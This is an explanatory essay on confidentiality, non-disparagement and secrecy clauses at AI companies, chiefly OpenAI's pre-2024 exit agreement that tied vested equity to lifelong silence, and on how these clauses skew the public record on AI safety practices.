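# Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements at AI companies, and how they bias public evidence

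## Why outsiders depend on former employees, and what those employees sign

Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements limit what current and former employees may say about a company. Employers of every kind use them, but they matter more at companies that build advanced AI, because much of what the public knows about how those companies make safety decisions comes from former employees. If the agreements silence some of these people but not others, the public record will be biased, and anyone who relies on it has to estimate the direction and size of the bias.

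AI companies publish safety policies, test results and rules for when a model may go to customers. These documents describe the formal procedure, but they seldom show whether the safety team could really have delayed a launch, or whether anyone ran a test the company had promised to run. To give a small example, many OpenAI employees with no direct part in the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened, according to a press report excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), and no launch announcement would have mentioned that.

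Outsiders also depend on employees to learn the effects of a reorganisation. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* covered the move and the worry that the team would lose access and independence. Outsiders can see that the team has moved, but its members would have to tell them whether it now sees less of new models than before. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner reports that senior managers insisted Google would not give way over a Pentagon AI deal, and that the company then quietly signed it. The deal might have become public without Turner's account, but the managers' assurances probably would not have.

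Watchdog groups also rely on insiders. Nolan (2025) reported that two nonprofits compiled "The OpenAI Files", a critical dossier on the company's governance and safety culture, from legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. Media coverage of AI companies often relies on insiders too, so watchdog groups probably depend on them more than that list suggests.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their protective measures worked, but had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said employees could not fill this gap because broad confidentiality agreements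 let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They may have feared breaching a contract, but their anonymity is equally consistent with fear of losing a job.

### What each contract forbids

Press accounts often call all of these contracts "NDAs", which hides differences that matter a great deal here.

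A *confidentiality agreement*, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids the signer from sharing non-public information, whether it makes the company look good or bad. For example, a former employee who signed one is not allowed to reveal whether managers overruled the safety team or deferred to it.

A *non-disparagement clause* is a promise not to criticise the company, even by saying things that are true or already public. Someone who signed one would break it by calling a botched launch reckless, even if they only read about the launch in the newspaper and disclosed nothing.

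A *secrecy-of-terms clause* is a promise not to reveal that the agreement, or a clause in it, exists. Milder versions cover only the contents, especially the sum of money. The exit agreement OpenAI used until May 2024 had a strict version. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, as quoted by Willison.

A *mutual clause* is a non-disparagement clause that binds the company as well as the employee, so that neither may run the other down.

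In a *general release*, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, includes a sample release in which the employee accepts a payment as complete and final settlement of every claim up to the date of the agreement. A general release does not restrict speech, but employers commonly put it in the same document as the silence clauses, so an employee who wants the payment has to agree to those clauses too.

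### When people sign, and what they get for it

A contract needs an exchange, and lawyers call what is given in return for a promise "consideration". The EEOC defines it as something of value to which the person is not already entitled, so payment for holiday an employee has already earned does not qualify. Whether a silence clause is binding therefore depends partly on when the person signed it and whether they received something they were not already entitled to.

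New employees sign a confidentiality agreement with the rest of their paperwork, in exchange for the job. Non-disparagement clauses are less common at this stage, but many staff at Google DeepMind in London signed one on joining, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026). The restriction runs for life, though Google says that it does not apply it to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) noted. People who sign at hiring have not yet seen anything inside the company to criticise, so they cannot know what criticism they are agreeing to withhold.

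Employees who resign usually have no reason to sign anything new. The confidentiality agreement they signed on their first day stays in force, and the employer offers no extra money. OpenAI, however, made equity that departing employees had already earned depend on their signing a further agreement.

Severance is money paid to someone whom the company dismisses or lays off, usually in return for signing an agreement. According to the EEOC, senior executives often negotiate severance when they join, while other employees typically first see the agreement when they leave. The payment may be a lump sum, such as a percentage of annual salary, or continued salary for a fixed period. In return, the employer gets a general release of legal claims, and in many standard templates also a non-disparagement clause and secrecy about the terms. In one case the EEOC describes, a worker laid off from a car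 assembly plant released all her claims for $100,000. Employees can refuse to sign, in which case they lose only the severance, which they weren't already owed.

A settlement comes later, when a former employee has sued or threatened to and the company pays to end the dispute. By then both sides have accusations to make and the employee probably has a lawyer, so a settlement is a likely place to find a mutual non-disparagement clause.

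### Four sentences put to the test

A former employee might, for example, want to say four things in public, the first about a review whose details the company has never published.

| Sentence | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause (one-way or mutual) | Secrecy-of-terms clause | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The launch review took one week" | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |
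| "The review was inadequate" | Usually no breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| "I left because I lost trust in the leadership" | No breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| "I may not discuss my exit terms" | Usually no breach | Usually no breach | Breach, if the clause covers the agreement's existence | No breach |

A confidentiality agreement blocks facts and a non-disparagement clause blocks judgements, but the two can overlap. That a review took one week is a fact, but listeners who think a proper review takes two months will hear a criticism, so a cautious person with a non-disparagement clause will leave the number out. Calling the review inadequate is a judgement, but it also discloses that there was a review if nobody outside knew about it.

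The two contracts limit what outsiders can learn in different ways. A former employee bound only by a confidentiality agreement can call the review inadequate but cannot give the evidence, so listeners have to take the claim on trust. One bound only by a non-disparagement clause could in principle say how long the review lasted and let others draw the conclusion. Most people who sign a non-disparagement clause have already signed a confidentiality agreement, so they can do neither, though they can still offer general praise.

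A real example of the third sentence comes from William Saunders (2024), who told a US Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith" that the company would by itself make responsible decisions about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). The statement contains no document, date or design, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement does not cover it. A non-disparagement clause, as usually worded, would cover it, although testimony has separate legal protection.

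The fourth sentence may be the most useful of the four to a listener, because it shows that the speaker is silent because of a contract. A strict secrecy-of-terms clause forbids that sentence too. Suppose a friend who is thinking of joining the company asks a former employee what it was like. The former employee isn't allowed to criticise the company or explain why they can't. They can change the subject or mention the good parts, and the friend will probably take either as mild approval.

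A mutual clause leaves the employee's column of the table unchanged but also restricts the company, which can no longer answer with "we were about to dismiss her anyway". Employees ask for this clause because it protects their reputations, but the public may then hear neither account. The general release permits all four sentences but still indirectly reduces the public evidence, because people who have given up their claims rarely sue, and lawsuits are one of the few ways internal emails and sworn statements become public.

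A confidentiality agreement can slant the public record because the company can choose which confidential information to release. It can publish the story of a launch that its safety team delayed and keep quiet about one that went ahead over the team's objections, while a former employee who knows both stories can't tell either. If no one ever released confidential information, outsiders would have less information but not obviously slanted information, since the agreement covers good and bad news alike. A non-disparagement clause slants the record even without selective release, because it removes only criticism.

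### Why companies ask for silence

AI companies have good reasons for confidentiality, and their critics accept some of them. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks for freedom to raise risk-related concerns "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected", and says that people reporting a concern should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company's advantage may lie in training methods that a departing researcher could explain to a competitor in an afternoon. Without some enforceable duty of secrecy, the company would have to hide those methods from most of its staff, so fewer insiders could judge whether the work was safe.

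Security is a separate reason for confidentiality, and a strong one at AI companies. A precise account of how a model's safeguards fail also shows people how to get around them. An attacker who learns that a company never tested for a particular weakness knows where to try first. Details of how a company protects a model's weights likewise help attackers steal them, and anyone who has these numerical parameters can run the model. Confidentiality also protects colleagues, because personnel files and internal complaints concern people who have not agreed to appear in anyone's public statement.

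These reasons do little to justify non-disparagement clauses. Saying "I left because I lost trust in the leadership" reveals no method, security flaw or private information about a colleague. The usual defence of the clauses is that people who have just been dismissed may have a partial or mistaken idea of why, and may repeat it in public. The employer often cannot reply, because the true reasons involve other employees' confidences or because anything it says may be used in a lawsuit. Even a claim that would fail in court costs money to defeat. On this view, the employer pays severance for a clean break, and the non-disparagement clause protects it from damage to its reputation that a release of legal claims would not prevent.

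That argument is reasonable when a dismissed employee is offered extra money and is free to turn it down. It is much weaker for a safety researcher who resigned on good terms, because there is no contested dismissal to keep quiet about. The clause also covers both fair and unfair criticism. Employers keep the terms secret for a separate reason: they don't want one leaver's payment to become the next leaver's opening demand. That justifies hiding the sum, but not the fact that the person has promised not to criticise.

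### Why a private company keeps a hold on people who have left

Equity can give a company leverage, beyond the threat of a lawsuit, over a former employee who has spent the severance money or never took any. Technology workers often accept a relatively low starting salary in return for equity, a share in the company's value, and it often makes up most of their pay, as Business Insider explained. Equity *vests*, meaning that the employee earns it in stages on a schedule set out in the contract. Employees tend to regard *vested equity*, the part already earned, as theirs, like last month's salary. Before OpenAI restructured, its employees' equity took the form of *profit participation units*, or PPUs.

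Anyone who holds vested shares in a listed company can sell them on the stock exchange without asking the company. Shares in a private company are not traded there, so its staff may wait years for a *tender offer*, an organised sale in which holders may turn their equity into cash. Fortune (2024) observed that these sales had become increasingly important to tech workers as fewer companies listed their shares. The company helps decide when a tender offer takes place and who may take part, so it can prevent a former employee from cashing out without taking away any of their equity.

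OpenAI's rules gave it more than one way to limit what former employees could gain from their equity. Until June 2024 it excluded those who had gone to competitors from its official tender offers, according to CNBC reporting carried by Newsio (2024). Its documents also allowed it to redeem a person's holding, at its own discretion, for cash at fair market value. Early employees of a fast-growing company hope to make most of their money from future growth, which they would lose in a forced sale at the current price. Such powers can make people careful even if the company never uses them. In late May 2024, one former employee wrote to OpenAI that there were questions to settle before he and others could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity", according to an earlier CNBC report also carried by Newsio (2024). He asked whether OpenAI would exclude anyone from tender offers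 or force anyone to sell, and under what circumstances.

A stock-market listing removes most of a company's control over former employees' share sales, because they no longer need an invitation to sell once shares trade freely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early staff presumably hold far more than recent arrivals. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing on June 8, 2026 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*).

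The change takes time, because insiders usually have to hold their shares for a set period after a listing. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), billions of Anthropic shares were still under such a lock-up in the first week of trading, when the price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30. Someone who holds locked shares has a reason not to say anything that might lower the price, regardless of what they have signed.

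## OpenAI's exit agreement and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI had to sign a release agreement to be sure of keeping their vested equity units. In signing, they promised not to criticise the company and to keep the agreement's terms secret.

The arrangement became public in the week that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and outsiders wondered why former staff were saying so little. On May 17, 2024, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that former staff had signed an agreement that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for life, which helped explain their silence. Five days later, Vox published a second article by Piper along with key documents, so anyone can check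 most of how the arrangement worked against the contracts.

### How a release of claims became a promise of silence

OpenAI's employees held their equity as units in a holding company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of the units vested on the first anniversary and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. The agreement also gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they did not sign, their units, including the vested ones, would be "cancelled and reduced to zero".

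An employee who noticed that line on joining had little reason to worry about it. Someone with no plan to sue loses nothing by signing a general release, and the clause did not mention criticism. But the clause required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI decide later what the release would contain. The agreement listed a few rights that the release could not take away, including the right to bring claims over anything that happened after the departure, but freedom to speak was not among them.

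When an employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) wrote in its acknowledgment letter that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The release had 25 numbered paragraphs. It offered no money, but an employee who signed would "retain all equity Units" that had vested by their last day of work.

It is doubtful whether letting leavers keep their vested equity counts as consideration. A leaver could argue that OpenAI was paying them with their own property. OpenAI could answer that the units had always carried the 60-day condition, so nobody had ever owned them unconditionally. That answer is reasonable for a plain release of claims but weaker for the silence clauses, because the condition employees had accepted with their equity described only a release of claims.

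The non-disparagement paragraph forbade "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, if made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation and libel involve false statements, but a true statement can be derogatory, and the paragraph had no exception for truth. It also protected the company's officers, employees and investors. It had no end date, which is why Piper described it as a lifelong ban, and OpenAI did not promise in return not to disparage the employee. In the same paragraph, the employee promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective staff. Someone who advised a friend against taking a job there might have broken that promise without criticizing the company.

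The paragraph on secrecy required the employee to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential", "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but were liable if any of those people passed it on. The published text is slightly looser than the ban Piper described, because it covers the terms and the settlement amount but does not mention the agreement's existence. Employees could arguably have said that they had signed an agreement, but saying that it contained a non-disparagement clause would have disclosed a term. Few people would risk losing their equity by relying on that distinction.

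Another paragraph restated the duty of confidentiality very broadly. Its examples of protected information included "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies", which would cover almost any account of how the company made a decision.

The agreement still allowed signers to give information to government agencies, take part in their investigations and obey court orders, and they kept any labour-law rights that a contract cannot waive. A former employee could therefore have taken a complaint about safety testing to a federal agency, but would have risked breaching the agreement by making the same complaint to a journalist.

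Former employees who signed could still lose their equity. If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover anything it had given under the agreement, expressly including the units, along with its legal fees. Disputes over the agreement would mostly go to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the losing side would normally pay the winner's legal fees. A former employee who tested the clause would have risked the equity and two sets of legal bills, and the public would probably have learned little from the case.

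### Seven days to sign

The holding company's agreement gave employees 60 days to sign a release and keep their units, but in two cases Vox found, the release lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days. Someone who missed that deadline still had 53 days to save the units, but they needed a release that OpenAI would accept, so they would have had to ask the company for another one.

OpenAI resisted requests for more time. When one employee asked for an extra week to review the papers, a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative wrote, "If you don't sign, it could impact your equity," adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about the claim that this was "by the book". One,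 the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Most departing employees gave in, according to Vox. One man instead declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and sent new papers with a different threat: unless he signed, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

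For a former employee who wanted to turn the equity into money, being excluded from tender offers was nearly as serious a threat as losing the equity. The Aestas agreement barred holders from transferring their units without the company's consent, so he could not just find a private buyer. It also let the manager of the holding company, an OpenAI entity, choose who could take part in each tender offer. Waiting for a share of the profits was a poor substitute, because the first page of the agreement carried a warning that the company might never make any. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could exclude him from tender offers and still say truthfully that it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

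Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply does not address people who refused to sign. It is also hard to reconcile with CNBC's later report that OpenAI had excluded competitors' employees.

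Former employees told Piper they also worried about the company's other powers, since a promise not to use one left the rest in place. Vox reported that OpenAI could reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. The contract is narrower, allowing this only when the company removes a holder on certain grounds, but one of those grounds is very broad. OpenAI could remove a former employee if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company", and a company lawyer could have argued that damaging public criticism met that test.

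### What Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and what he kept

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024. In an email to his team, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald.

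He refused to sign the exit papers, so he was not bound by their non-disparagement or new confidentiality terms. The confidentiality agreement from his hiring still applied, and he said publicly that this meant he was not completely free to speak. He explained that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, although he was not yet sure what he would say.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. He had earlier estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to a reader that this total included the equity. These figures imply that the family had about $2 million with the equity and $300,000 without it.

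Accounts differ on whether he lost the money. Piper's first article, based on his own public statements, said he had to surrender it. The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded an episode, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a couple of months after his departure became news, and its introduction also put the personal cost at millions of dollars. TIME wrote that the refusal "would have cost him approximately $2 million", and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that later interviewed him, wrote only that he had risked giving up millions. The New York Times said he was prepared to forfeit all of it.

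The more cautious versions are probably right. In late May 2024 OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, promising that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". That promise covered Kokotajlo, so he most likely kept his units. If his employment ended in April, the 60-day deadline that would have forced OpenAI to decide fell between May 31 and June 29, after the company had backed down. But when he refused, he had good reason to think the equity was gone, and he said so.

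People often cite Kokotajlo as someone who gave up a fortune for the right to speak. When he refused to sign, he didn't know whether he would keep his equity, so his refusal is strong evidence of how much he valued that right, but it doesn't show that OpenAI carried out the threat.

### Why a threat can work without being used

After Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

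None of the published documents contradicts the claim, and Piper did not report any cancellations. But even if the claim is true, we can infer little from it about how well the threat worked. Most people signed, and OpenAI would have had a reason to cancel units only when somebody refused, so a threat that worked on everyone would have led to no cancellations.

Departing employees also had to decide without knowing that OpenAI had never carried out its threat. The company had told them in writing that refusing to sign could affect their equity. Former colleagues who had been through the same process were best placed to tell them otherwise, but those who had signed could not discuss the terms. Someone with $1.7 million at stake and seven days to consider a 25-paragraph contract might have put the chance of cancellation at only 10%. Refusing would still have meant an expected loss of $170,000,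 in exchange for the freedom to make criticisms they might never want to make. The expected loss also understates the risk for a family with most of its wealth in OpenAI equity, because the family would either keep that wealth or lose nearly all of it.

Equity of this kind can worry people even when nobody is threatening to take it. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to" his vested equity, which was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He was worried because the equity was locked up and he could only wait, not because of a silence clause. Employees who left in early 2024 had that worry too, and the company was also threatening their equity.

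Some of the people who signed presumably had no criticism to withhold and signed to keep their equity. The contracts show how strong the incentive to stay silent was, but not how many people would have spoken without it.

### What Altman and Kwon said, and what they had signed

On May 18, the day after Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about potential equity cancellation, but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for the team not catching it sooner.

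Vox then published documents with both men's signatures. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, dated April 10, 2023, in three places. Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the exit letter that made keeping vested units conditional on signing a release. Vox reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release with the silence clauses.

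These documents prove that OpenAI had the power to cancel vested equity, that it told leavers so, and that Altman had signed a document granting that power thirteen months before he apologised for it. They don't prove that he had read it. The 60-day clause is on page 51 of the Aestas agreement, and chief executives sign many documents drafted by lawyers. The clause also doesn't mention non-disparagement, so even a careful reader of the agreement would not have learned what OpenAI was putting into the release. Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". If that means he knew how the company was using the clause to silence people, it goes further than the evidence.

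Altman denied knowing about the cancellation provision, but the agreement he signed contains it. For his denial to be true, he must have signed without noticing a clause that could cancel his employees' main form of pay, or forgotten it within about a year. Either is possible. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not directly answer.

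Kwon's position is harder to defend. The exit letter is short and plainly states the link between the release and the units, and Kwon was the company's top lawyer when he signed it. He may have signed it as a form letter without reading it closely, but the requirement was easy to find. His message also doesn't make clear whether, by "caught", he meant that the team had discovered a clause nobody remembered or had decided that a familiar clause was indefensible.

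The switch to the tender-offer threat makes the first explanation less likely, at least for the staff who handled departures. Someone at OpenAI responded to a departing employee's legal challenge by invoking a different power in the same set of agreements, and described signing as "required by company policy". This suggests that the staff involved knew the contracts well. Vox could not establish who had authorised the switch, so it is weak evidence about Altman or Kwon personally.

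Sources also disagree about whether the practice began in 2017 or 2019. For the threat to equity, 2019 is much more plausible. Kwon gave that date, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm that year, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a news report on court testimony by the company's president. Before that, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no equity of this kind to threaten. It could have asked earlier leavers to promise silence in exchange for something else, which might explain the 2017 date. The published contracts date only from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show whether the release already contained a non-disparagement clause in 2019 or OpenAI added it later.

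## What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024 and what it left in force

On May 23, 2024, the day after Vox published the contracts, OpenAI sent a memo to its former employees and gave a statement to the press. It ended some of its silence clauses, only promised not to use others, and kept any that were mutual. Quartz described this as OpenAI "reversing a controversial policy", which could easily lead readers to conclude that all the clauses had ended.

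### Four kinds of withdrawal

Suppose a former employee signed the exit agreement in 2022 and now wants to publish an essay calling OpenAI's launch reviews inadequate. Even if OpenAI promises not to cancel their equity, the essay would still breach the contract, and OpenAI could sue for damages.

If OpenAI promises not to enforce the clause, the author doesn't have to fear a lawsuit either, as long as the company keeps its word. But this *non-enforcement promise* leaves the clause in the contract. The author would still be breaking their own promise by publishing the essay, and later management might interpret OpenAI's commitment differently.

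A *release* ends the duty, so publishing the essay would not breach the agreement. Removing the clause from future contracts helps only colleagues who have yet to leave, not this author, who has already signed.

The difference between non-enforcement and release matters more to people who keep promises for reasons other than fear of a lawsuit. A promise not to enforce already makes a lawsuit less likely, since a company that sued a critic after promising not to would look terrible and might well lose. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who heads research at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote that financial penalties had never influenced her decisions, and that signing had probably affected her mainly because she wanted a reputation for abiding by what she signed.

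### What OpenAI wrote, sentence by sentence

CNBC saw the memo and quoted the press statement. Barnes and other recipients described their own emails in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The emails also mention "non-solicitation", a promise not to recruit former colleagues.

| OpenAI's words | Where they appeared | Kind of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
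| Leavers "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep vested units | Memo | None |
| OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units" | Memo | Promise not to cancel equity |
| OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | Email to leavers with equity | Non-enforcement promise |
| OpenAI will not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms in other contracts | Memo | Non-enforcement promise |
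| "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" | Email to someone employed in 2017 | Release from two clauses |
| "We'll remove nondisparagement clauses from our standard departure paperwork" | Press statement | Removal from future contracts |
| "we'll release former employees", unless the clause was mutual | Press statement | Promise of a release, with an exception |

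None of the sentences quoted from the memo is a release. OpenAI used that word in its press statement, to describe something it was going to do. Andrew Carr, who had left OpenAI in 2021, posted the whole memo online. Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) accurately described the memo as a promise not to enforce the contract.

Some people did get a release. Barnes reported that OpenAI emailed her to say it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses of her exit agreement. For other documents she had signed, it said only that it did "not intend to enforce" such clauses. She was unsure of the email's legal status, because the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties.

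The person employed in 2017 had signed an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause but no threat to their equity. This suggests that OpenAI used such clauses about two years before it added the threat.

OpenAI released this former employee from two clauses of the agreement, but not from the duty to keep it secret. The former employee could now criticize OpenAI, but thought that announcing the release would reveal the agreement. They wrote to human resources for permission to mention it and got it, but someone less persistent might have said nothing.

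OpenAI had drafted the agreement so that departing employees kept their units only while it stayed in effect, so ending the whole agreement would, on paper, have put their equity back in doubt. OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units deals with that problem, provided the company keeps it.

### Did the release reach everyone?

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees, but outsiders could not tell which ones. About a week later, the LessWrong post counted over 500 former staff who might have signed, based on an incomplete list compiled partly from the site AI Watch. Only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The post invited anyone free of the obligations to comment or email with updates for its spreadsheet.

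The name comes from the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If one arrives, the company deletes the statement, and readers who notice can infer why. The LessWrong version differs slightly because nobody had posted a statement in advance. It relies on people who are free to speak saying so, which makes the silence of the others more noticeable.

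The writers worried most about former employees who now worked in AI policy or tested AI models for safety, such as Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. A regulator who has promised never to criticise a company they review has a conflict of interest, and if the promise is secret, nobody can take it into account. The same promise from an engineer at an unrelated firm deprives the public of one opinion, while an evaluator's promise could affect a judgement that governments and other companies rely on.

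The count of five is weak evidence that hundreds of people were still bound. The list of 500 covered people who might have signed, and some had not. The post originally named at least nine people in prominent policy and evaluation jobs. Three of them, including Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute, replied that they had never signed, and Barnes replied that OpenAI had recently released her. If a third of the nine had never signed, the number of signers could be well below 500, although nine people picked for their jobs are not a representative sample.

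Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been released from his non-disparagement agreement but still had a financial interest in the company, thought the post exaggerated in other ways. The post treated the clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable, which would cover much regulation. Hilton took the clause to forbid only stealing those relationships, and the writers conceded that he might be right. He also argued that people in policy jobs usually avoid disparaging companies anyway, so they don't seem partisan, and that some of these jobs require them to give up their equity.

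Other commenters replied that this missed the problem of trust. An official may sincerely believe that the clause never influenced their work, but outsiders can't check. The commenters seem right to me about what the public can know, though Hilton may also be right that few officials felt constrained day to day.

Piper wrote in the discussion that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the release all told her later that OpenAI had released them. Many others had confirmed the same, and nobody had told her they were still bound. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of no one who had signed after 2019 without getting the email. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

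Piper said most recipients simply hadn't announced it. Hilton suggested this was because some were still deciding what to say, some didn't want their names attached to a controversy, and many didn't want to criticise their old employer and so saw little to announce. He also mentioned the remaining legal ambiguity and other ways the company could retaliate.

Piper's evidence is better than the count. Former employees who talk to an investigative reporter are not typical, but a company would most want to keep them silent, so a selective release would probably have left some of them out. The critics still had a fair point about officials and evaluators, who had more reason than most to clear the matter up. The remaining gap is among people who left before 2019, who may never have received a release if they didn't know to ask for one.

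### Mutual clauses and the founders of Anthropic

OpenAI excluded mutual non-disparagement agreements from its concessions both in the May statement and that summer, when Kwon answered a group of US senators. NDTV reported his pledge that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases where they were mutual. The exception has some logic, since the former employee also holds a promise from OpenAI and may want to keep it. But OpenAI could have offered to end both promises wherever the former employee agreed.

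OpenAI did not say who had such clauses. Piper wrote that they included Sutskever and "likely also Anthropic leadership". Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered only the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a few other senior people. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, its closest competitor, in 2021.

OpenAI excluded mutual clauses from its release, and these three people used to work there. But it is an inference that they signed mutual clauses and that those clauses still apply. Neither Piper nor Hilton cited a document. The guess is plausible because senior people leaving together to start a rival would have had the bargaining power to demand a mutual promise, and both sides would have had reasons to want one. But the founders could also have refused to sign anything, signed the ordinary one-way clause and been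 released from it in 2024, or negotiated a clause that has since expired.

One commenter asked whether people should now assume that Anthropic's leaders were still bound by the agreement. Two informed guesses are not enough to support that assumption, and it does not apply to everyone at Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, for example, is on the post's list of people not subject to the agreement.

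If the founders and OpenAI have a mutual non-disparagement clause, we can infer little from the founders' restraint about OpenAI's safety record or from OpenAI's restraint about them. Either side could say whether such a clause exists, unless they have also promised to keep that secret.

### Who may sell shares

The May memo did not deal with tender offers, which OpenAI had used as a threat against at least one person who refused to sign. Even without a threat, former employees typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two sales they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million.

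CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that OpenAI changed its stock sale rules in June 2024. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people who had gone to competitors could take part in sales. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any provision that forced equity holders to sell at fair market value, and to remove such provisions from its documents.

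OpenAI kept one preference for current staff. If holders want to sell more stock than investors have agreed to buy, OpenAI reduces how much former employees can sell. In the December 2024 sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank, about 400 current and former employees held $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion, according to Goldman (2024) in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*. Current employees could sell up to $10 million each regardless of demand. Former employees had the same limit, but OpenAI guaranteed them only $2 million each, which had previously been the most they could sell.

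Goldman noted that the Amodeis and Clark would seemingly have been eligible to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees were taking part.

The June changes also did not cover "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give vested equity to charity and gain a tax advantage. According to messages described in the CNBC report carried by Newsio, future rounds would probably be open only to active employees. This could matter to safety researchers who intend to give their money away. Barnes, who had pledged 80% of her OpenAI equity to charity, wrote that the company had not allowed her to donate it directly.

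A month after the rule change, U.S. senators wrote to Altman asking him to commit to removing any other provisions that could penalise employees who raised concerns publicly, such as the power to block sales in tender offers. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel vested equity and had updated its documents accordingly, but it did not answer the question about tender offers. Equal limits on sales help former employees as a group, but they do not prevent OpenAI from excluding a particular critic.

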